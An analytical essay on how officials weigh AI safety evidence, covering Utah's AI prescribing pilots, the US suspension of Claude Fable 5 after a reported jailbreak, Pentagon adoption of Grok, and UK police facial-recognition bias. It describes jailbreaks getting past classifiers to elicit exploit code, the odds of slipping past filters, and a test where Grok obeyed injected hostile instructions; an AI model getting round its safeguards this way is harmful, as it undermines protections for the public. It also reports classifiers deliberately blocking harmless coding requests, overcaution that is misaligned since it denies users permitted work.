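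The state did change the trial in smaller ways. At first, the program could leave phase one after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The board had questioned some drugs in March, but other critics and the trial's own data may also have prompted these changes.

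The state looks weakest on treating like cases alike. Officials cited the approval process's unnamed medical reviewers as a reason for confidence, while the department dismissed the concerns of 11 named clinicians as misperceptions. The difference may be justified, because the reviewers had studied the proposal before launch and the board had not. But the state could have shown the board the same material, and it has not said whether the reviewers supported the trial overall or only suggested improvements.

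The best defence of the April refusal is that a physician approved every renewal and the board had no test data. The board's letter gave a clinical judgement about renewals in general. Its members had not yet seen how Doctronic's AI performed, so they would probably have written a similar letter whether it was good or bad. The letter was therefore weak evidence that this particular program was flawed, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and officials could give it full weight without changing their estimate much. Suspension would also have stopped the collection of data both sides needed. Doctors also have a professional interest in who may prescribe, although officials did not use this against the board.

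Doctronic's founders also defended the program by arguing that the existing system is more dangerous. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes their claim that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That share includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a renewal program would help only some of these people. The state did not rely on this argument, and its AI office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The decision was therefore not a clear case of judging that the benefits outweighed the risks.

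The board's best reply is that it had no test data because the state had not consulted it. Its knowledge would have been most useful before the agreement was signed, when officials were choosing the drugs, the measurements and the conditions for moving to the next phase. Independent pharmacists and the state had reviewed the original list, yet the office later removed two drugs from it. The later change to the 250-prescription rule also suggests that the original rule was too loose. The letter was weak evidence that the AI had a flaw, but it was more useful for identifying which flaws to look for, such as renewing a treatment that no longer suits the patient, which a physician who sees only the AI's summary could easily miss.

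The April refusal was probably not discounting, because phase one gave the state a specific and fairly strong reason to continue. The state's failure to consult the board before launch is harder to defend. If officials now used the absence of harm in phase one to justify autonomous renewals, they would be overvaluing a reassuring finding. If they gave no further reason, they would also be discounting the doctors' warnings.

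### The board's part in later trials

The board and the AI office discussed closer cooperation at a meeting on 18 June. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), one member, the physician assistant James Sutton, complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". Smith asked whether the board had the authority to propose a working group. The State of Utah's slides for the meeting, *AI in Clinical Medicine*, listed the lack of a defined route for board review among the gaps in regulation. The AI office asked the board to help it evaluate about 40 new proposals.

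The board has since formed an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on clinical proposals before they are approved. The office also plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (30 July 2026), 11 organisations cited Utah's decision to continue as a reason for medical boards elsewhere to oppose AI renewals.

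On 5 October Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which an AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and issues new prescriptions. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

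Boyd said the state had included members of the medical licensing board in developing the trial, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. This is a clear improvement on the Doctronic launch, but it doesn't mean the full board approved the trial. Boyd did not say what the members advised or how much of their advice the office followed.

Nolla's conditions are stricter than Doctronic's were at launch. For the first 100 patients, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription in advance. To move past this stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have refused. Doctronic's results would fail the 95% threshold at 91% or pass it at 97%, depending on which disagreements count, so officials also have to specify how to count them. A severe injury to a patient would stop autonomous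 prescribing and bring back full review by physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm caused by the AI.

Nolla faces stricter rules than Doctronic, even though acne creams are less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list. The office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one, and it had also learned from the earlier trial. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the office had said that any continuation would require a new decision. The working group can comment on such decisions, but only the AI office and the Division can sign for the state, and they can still do so over the board's objection.

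## Urgency and distrust: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took about a day to impose a suspension, roughly as long as Utah's officials had taken to refuse one. On Thursday 11 June the chief executive of Amazon told the Treasury Secretary that his researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic had released two days earlier. By Friday night Anthropic had taken Fable and a related model, Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Before the release, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a general way through them. Critics of the order think officials gave too little weight to those tests, while the officials think Anthropic didn't take Amazon's warning seriously enough.

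### From release to restored access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company limited access to about 40 organisations, arguing that the model's offensive abilities made a wider release too dangerous. The access programme, Project Glasswing, let members repair their software before attackers found the flaws.

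Officials became uneasy about who was using Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, which the administration approved, and then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Officials then considered export controls but held off after Anthropic withdrew the company's access, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*.

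On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

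Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a similar source, who said that the government had helped to test Fable and approved its deployment.

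Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan write that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised his researchers' findings on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

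On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's leaders replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order still allowed to use them.

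Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July.

### The evidence on 12 June

The public accounts show which evidence existed when Lutnick signed the letter and who had at least some of it, but nobody outside the government knows exactly what he had read.

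| Evidence | Who produced it | Who had it by 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break Fable's safeguards before release | Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers | Anthropic, and each group for its own tests |
| Report of a jailbreak | Amazon's researchers | Amazon, Anthropic and the officials Amazon briefed |
| Warnings from at least five other companies | Those companies | Senior officials |
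| Spoken account of the jailbreak | US officials | Anthropic |
| Concerns about who had access to Mythos | US officials, partly from Anthropic's own lists | Officials and Anthropic |
| Test of Mythos against classified systems | National Security Agency (NSA) | The agency's director and at least one senator |

The pre-release tests were the main evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the tests showed that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model on the market. It also says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. This summary of the results is Anthropic's own, but there is some independent evidence that the safeguards were strict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations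 could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. However, a filter that is strict with ordinary requests can still be bypassed.

Thousands of hours of testing is also less than it sounds. If skilled testers needed 5,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, they would have a 67% chance of finding none in 2,000 hours. A thousand users who each spent two hours on the problem would match those hours in an evening, though few would have the testers' skill. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

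Amazon's researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Officials may have had the report itself, because Axios writes that Amazon called them to share it. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", but officials may have known more than they told the company.

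The calls from other companies are hard to weigh because their content is not public. They would amount to five more findings if each company had tested Fable and found its own way around the safeguards, but would add almost nothing if the companies had all just heard about Amazon's result.

The NSA's test concerned how much harm the technology could do. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, told him on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise, according to a report in The Economist relayed by TechSpot. If the claim is accurate, it is a strong reason to keep an unguarded Mythos away from attackers, but it does not show whether Fable's safeguards would hold.

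### What later tests added

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, then published a comparison of Fable with other models. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every other model Anthropic tried, at least eight in total, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

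Anthropic ran this comparison to defend its own product, so it deserves some suspicion. However, a false claim would have been risky, because the government also had access to the other models, and officials with Amazon's report could have repeated the tests quickly. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, partly supported Anthropic's claim. Anthropic had sent her the report, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. She thought it showed ordinary defensive work that every capable model can do. Her judgement carries weight because she has long coordinated the repair of software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, although Anthropic chose her as a reader.

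Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This figure again rests on the company's word. Even if it is exact, it is weak evidence about Fable's safeguards as a whole. A developer that trains a filter to stop one known technique will probably get a high score on that technique, whether its other defences are good or bad. Nor is 99% the same as a closed door. At a block rate of exactly 99%, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. (Anthropic says that in the few cases that slip past, the model may give information too general to help an attacker.)

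The most valuable later evidence should be CAISI's, because CAISI is the government's own testing body and has no model to sell. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That wording is Anthropic's, and the company gives no scores, methods or dates. The date matters because, if CAISI reached its view of the original safeguards before 12 June, the government suspended Fable despite a favourable finding by its own testers. If CAISI reached that view afterwards, the finding may be why officials relented.

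Lutnick's public statement did not settle this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, along with two weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Diversion risk, the chance that a technology ends up with the wrong people, depends partly on safeguards and partly on who has access.

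### The case against the order

The order's critics thought it gave more weight to a phone call than to months of preparation and thousands of hours of tests. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, so finding one was no surprise and should have changed few minds. The company warned that if governments withdrew every model with such a weakness, no developer could release any model.

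The speed of the decision left little time for technical work. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He denied that the government had acted on a phone call, and said it had relied on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His answer is in tension with Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and it does not establish whether CAISI had assessed Amazon's report before Lutnick signed.

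Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration may help explain the suspension. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Anthropic's models. Axios's *They screwed us* reports an administration official as saying that "everybody" had called Anthropic a bad actor, and that some colleagues who had wanted to give it a chance now had doubts. Another source said the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". An official who distrusts a company has a reason to doubt its own test results, but distrust doesn't make a jailbreak more dangerous. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Senator Warner, who favours closer oversight of AI, as saying that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives.

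Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter from security professionals asking the government to lift the controls. More than 80 people had signed it by 15 June. The signatories argued that other models could do what had alarmed officials and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. They also wanted future rules to go through a democratic process, with "appropriate time given to remediate" problems (Defense One, 2026), whereas Anthropic had been given 90 minutes.

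The number of signatures is weaker evidence about Amazon's finding than it may seem because, according to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read the report. They were well placed to judge what defenders need and what rival models can do, but they could not know whether Amazon had found something worse than Anthropic described. Officials could also agree with the letter that the suspension harms defenders and still consider the danger greater.

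The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the procedure. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that it was worse than a licensing agency for AI, which he also opposes, because an agency would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. He writes that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He adds that the government relied on verbal evidence and that no report of an expert evaluation has appeared. His claim about verbal evidence goes further than Anthropic's statement supports. He also says that nothing had hinted at export controls, which is wrong if Axios is correct that officials had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier. Neither problem affects his complaint that the government's standard for release is unknown.

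### The case for the order

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, was the administration's most public defender. On 13 June he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks's charge that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had played any part.

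A source close to Anthropic disputes that the company refused to resolve the issue, but both sides agree that Fable stayed online until the letter came. On this view, it was Anthropic that discounted a safety finding, and it had the usual reasons. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just launched its most capable product, and was judging a fault in its own product.

Anthropic responded the same day that GPT-5.5 and other models could do what Amazon had made Fable do. This addressed the substance of the finding, and later evidence mostly supports it, but nobody outside the company had confirmed it yet. Anthropic could have believed the finding was minor and still switched Fable off for a weekend while the government checked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company instead showed a "lack of seriousness".

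Amazon's warning is somewhat more credible because the company had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if Fable failed. However, Jassy was concerned about every leading developer, and he may not have expected officials to act against only one.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, made the best argument for the government. Its newsletter, *AISN #75*, pointed out that Anthropic considered the version without safeguards too great a risk to release. Fable's safety depended on its safeguards, whereas a model with no dangerous abilities would do little harm even with weak ones. If people could easily get round Fable's safeguards, it might pose the kind of danger that would prompt governments to intervene with any other technology.

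Anthropic examined whether the material Fable had produced was dangerous, and showed that it probably wasn't. But officials had to consider what Amazon's report implied about future attempts. If one group of researchers could get past the classifiers within days, another might reach the abilities that Anthropic had blocked.

Whether Amazon's finding justified suspending Fable depends on how often good safeguards fail in this way. Suppose officials had put the chance that outsiders could get Mythos-level hacking out of Fable at 2%, and would suspend it at 5%. That threshold implies that they considered leaving a breakable Fable online 19 times as bad as withdrawing a sound one. Amazon's finding would then justify suspension only if its likelihood ratio was at least 2.6. If all badly protected models have a narrow jailbreak of this kind, and 90% of well-protected ones do too, the ratio is only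 1.1 and the estimate barely changes. Officials might instead have reasoned that 90% of badly protected models would be jailbroken within two days, but only 30% of well-protected ones. The ratio would then be 3, and the estimate would rise to almost 6%.

Nobody has measured those rates. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the lower ratio, because it suggests that Amazon had reached only the mostly harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Stamos made a similar point in Axios's *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that Mythos is distinctive because it can turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully automatic attack, and that Amazon was not claiming Fable could search an entire operating system for flaws. An official who learned this on 12 June from the company under suspicion could reasonably want a few days to check it.

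A pause of a few days disrupts users little and is easy to reverse, so a low threshold can justify it. Over 18 days, the disruption grew and officials had more time to test Anthropic's claim. Urgency therefore justifies the suspension over the first weekend much better than in the second half of June, unless the joint review found problems that neither side has disclosed.

### Who knew, who answered and who else was affected

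It is unclear whether the people who decided had seen the favourable test results from AISI and the government's own testers. Some officials must have known about the results, because government staff took part in the pre-release tests. But Lutnick signed the letter, and Amazon's warning went to Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. He had been leading the government's response to Mythos, which makes his involvement less surprising. Nothing public shows that either man saw the results before the order.

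Officials only partly answered Anthropic's evidence. Reuters reported that Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). When Anthropic argued by phone that other models could do the same things, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Sacks replied the next day that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. His reply assumed that Amazon had reached the cyberweapon, which Anthropic disputed. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done beforehand and how Fable's abilities differed from those of other AI tools.

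The order's terms suggest that the jailbreak was only part of the reason for it. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable, though the jailbreak was almost no new evidence about Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. He also restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well. Both choices make more sense if officials were worried about who had access. Albergotti reports that the White House acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, so if this was a reason for the order, the company had no chance to rebut it.

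(Export controls were also simply a tool that the government had to hand, so the fit between the tool and the worry may be accidental.)

A better result from Fable's testers would therefore probably not have prevented the order. The NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that the order may have been ready in advance and that Amazon's findings were the final trigger. It also notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, whose anonymous sources in effect shifted some of the responsibility away from Amazon. However, officials had held back after the dispute over the Korean company. Amazon's warning evidently changed their decision, and without it Fable might have stayed online.

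The treatment of rival models is the most contested point. Anthropic and the open letter's signatories said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had reported. The order did not cover GPT-5.5 or Daybreak, an OpenAI product for finding and repairing software flaws. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

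The official's distinction is relevant because GPT-5.5's developer had not called the abilities behind its safeguards too dangerous to release. Two models can produce the same harmless output even though only one could do something much worse if its safeguards failed. The distinction justifies closer attention to Fable, but it does not show that Amazon's finding was evidence of such a failure. It also gives other developers little guidance, since the government has not published the level at which a model meets the Mythos bar.

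The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later lends its position some support. On 26 June OpenAI said that it had delayed the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and would limit it to a small group of vetted partners, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Officials acting only out of hostility to Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back its main rival. But the government made its request to OpenAI before the launch, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after the company had launched a model that, by Anthropic's account, the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still complained about the request, writing that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

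The decision to act on 12 June was probably not a clear case of discounting. Officials had a new warning from a credible source about a model that could do serious harm if its safeguards failed, and they had little time to check the company's reply. The evidence of discounting is stronger for the days that followed, when officials kept the models offline without publicly answering the comparison with weaker models. Their distrust of Anthropic was not an adequate answer to that comparison, though they may have had another that they kept secret.

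### The terms of reinstatement

Anthropic agreed to the conditions in Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. Sobhan lists these as proactively detecting and dealing with security risks, working with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Separately, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon and other companies to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

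The published conditions mostly concern cooperation. None sets a block rate, a number of testing hours or any other result that Fable had to achieve. Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The new classifier can't easily explain the whole reversal. If Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, as Anthropic says, then blocking it removed very little risk, and the case for letting Fable back was almost as good on 12 June as on 30 June. If the technique showed that the safeguards were weak in general, blocking that one route would leave the others open. Officials must have learned or come to value something else between those dates. CAISI's tests could have reassured them about the safeguards as a whole, which would be a proper response to new evidence. Officials could also have become more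 willing to trust Anthropic after it sent its engineers to Washington and accepted their terms.

The order in which access returned suggests that officials were concerned about who could use the models. Mythos 5 returned first, with fewer safeguards, but only for approved American organisations. Fable 5 returned for everyone five days later, with stronger safeguards. This order makes sense if officials were relying on either user restrictions or strong safeguards for protection. It makes less sense if Amazon's report was their only concern, because Mythos could do what the report described without a jailbreak.

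Part of the burden of the settlement falls on users, because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder the people who repair software. Whether this tradeoff is justified depends on how much danger the classifier removes, and Anthropic's own account implies that it removes very little.

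Kessler told Congress that the episode was a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models across the government, according to Swift (2026) in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, was more critical, describing a licensing system that officials were improvising while denying that it existed. The terms partly support Kahn's account. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, but named no test result that would lead him to do so.

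## Governments judging systems they want to use

In many decisions about AI, the government is also the customer, unlike in the suspension of Claude Fable 5, where officials were ruling on a product that other people used. For example, according to Storer's *Who governs police AI?* (2026), British police forces largely decide for themselves when to buy, try out and deploy AI tools. An agency in that position has a conflict of interest, because it gains from the system whose safety it has to judge.

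The conflict may lead officials who badly need a tool to accept a higher chance that it is flawed, which is outweighing and can be reasonable. It may also make them slower to believe that the flaw exists or does much harm, which is discounting. The temptation is probably stronger when other people would suffer from the system's failure. The military itself suffers if a chatbot leaks its secrets, but if a face search points to the wrong person, the police lose a few hours and detectives may question that person.

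### Grok at the Pentagon

In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced an agreement that lets federal agencies buy Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. GSA (2025) promised agencies "secure access to advanced reasoning models". An earlier deal had reportedly collapsed after Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X. An official told FedScoop that the GSA's AI safety team then analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the problems.

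GSA staff continued to worry about Grok. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), a team at the agency sent its senior officials a report on the model's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok too readily complied with harmful requests when it had no extra safeguards. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* adds that officials thought the model was easy to manipulate.

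The Pentagon had its own warnings about Grok. In November 2024, a classified NSA review found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon's responsible AI team sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said recent tests showed it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model relies on.

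In late February 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless agreed to allow Grok in classified settings, according to the Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

The Journal relied heavily on unnamed sources, but one published test is consistent with its reporting. In 2025 the security company SplxAI attacked Grok 4 without any added safeguards, and the model obeyed hostile instructions inserted into its prompts in over 99% of attempts. CyberScoop reported that Grok 4 had a security score of 0.3%, against 33% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. SplxAI has a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers, but that would not easily explain such a large gap between two models on the same test.

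The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI, which he called a national champion. He didn't address the findings. The contract terms were probably a stronger reason for wanting xAI, which had agreed to let the military use its model in all lawful scenarios. Anthropic had refused to allow this for Claude, and during that dispute the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The military had relied on Claude until then, so it had good reason to want another supplier. However, Gregory Allen, who used to work on the department's AI strategy, told the Journal that he did not consider xAI's model and Claude peers in performance.

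Officials could have answered several of the warnings on their merits. The GSA's quoted finding concerned Grok without safeguards, and the Pentagon could add them. The NSA's review was 15 months old and predated Grok 3 and Grok 4. A model that complies readily may be useful in war games, where officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary. These points don't answer the more recent finding on data poisoning, and Parnell's statement included no arguments of this kind.

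The NSA's conclusion deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, resigned two weeks before the Journal's report, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, a site where federal employees try out AI models, but Grok stayed off the site, largely because of safety concerns.

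The GSA still let other agencies buy Grok. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, told the Journal that the agency had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok "on schedule", which probably refers to the GSA's list of approved purchases. His answer described the procedure but not how the agency had assessed its own team's report. Listing a product and letting each buyer judge the risk can be reasonable, but buyers then need to see the report.

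On 15 March Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what testing his department had done and how it had dealt with each concern. Warren (2026) also asked whether safeguards would stop Grok from contributing to targeting errors. The answers would help show whether officials had rebutted the findings, accepted them but judged the benefits greater, or ignored them.

By September the Pentagon had added Grok for Government and a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026), both are accredited for certain sensitive but unclassified information. Such accreditation mainly concerns how securely a cloud service handles data, so it is weak evidence about whether the model still complies with dangerous requests. Grok for Government may have better safeguards than the models the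 GSA tested.

A department can decide that other considerations outweigh a finding only if it first accepts the finding, and the Pentagon has not publicly done so. Discounting is therefore the more likely explanation for the February decision, though classified tests could have given officials a good but undisclosed reason to doubt the finding.

### The police matching threshold

In Britain, internal documents show more clearly how officials weighed a finding. Police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software scores how closely each stored photograph resembles it. The *threshold* is the lowest score that counts as a potential match. Raising it reduces the number of wrong people the search returns but makes it miss more of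 the right ones.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) jointly provide the database. The Home Office also commissioned the safety test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. In the test, described in the NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), scientists searched about 180,000 custody photographs for 401 volunteers. Those photographs included one of the volunteer in some searches but not in others, where any match was therefore false.

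| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

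At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The widely reported ratio of almost 100 to 1 between Black and white women is less reliable, because the figure for white women probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio is about 5 to 1, but many more women in both groups are falsely matched.

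The test was also easier than police work in some respects. The volunteers' photographs were mostly good, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. But the test database held equal numbers from each group, while the real one, judging by arrests, contains far fewer Black women than white men, which would narrow the gap. An official could fairly cite that difference, but it would not eliminate the bias. When the scientists weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7, but only about 1% of the arrests.

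*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Police went back to a lower threshold the next month, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads.

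In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had hurt "operational effectiveness". This is close to pure outweighing, because the police accepted the finding and acted on it before deciding that investigative leads mattered more.

Whether they struck a good balance depends on how many of the lost leads were real, which the figures that Wilding and Boffey quote do not show. Police currently run about 25,000 searches a month, and the change would remove potential matches from 10,500 of them. If half of those searches had pointed to the right person, police would lose 5,250 good leads a month, a heavy loss. If only one in ten had, police would lose 1,050 good leads and avoid 9,450 searches that pointed only to the wrong people.

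Police had other ways to reduce the bias. At a threshold of 0.85 in the NPL's test, differences in false matches were not statistically significant, and the software still found the right person 97.4% of the time, though it would do worse with blurred images. Police could also have updated the software. Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the database ran version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. The vendor says its upgrades significantly reduced bias, a claim police could have tested before settling for the lower threshold.

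### How the Home Office presented the bias

The Home Office published the NPL's results on 4 December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) says the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but the *Summary* gives a success rate of over 99% at that threshold when the right person is in the database. If that figure comes from the NPL's test, the threshold must be about 0.8 or lower, where false matches differ sharply between groups.

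The phrase may be literally true if it refers only to searches for people who are not in the database, but officers cannot know in advance which searches those are. The ministry minimised the finding in public, while the NPCC assessed it more frankly in private.

The Home Office's main defence was human review. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any potential match, and police must look for other evidence before they act. This safeguard is relevant, but the NPL did not measure how well it corrects the bias, and it was already in place when the NPCC decided that the bias justified a higher threshold. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, which is some reassurance, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

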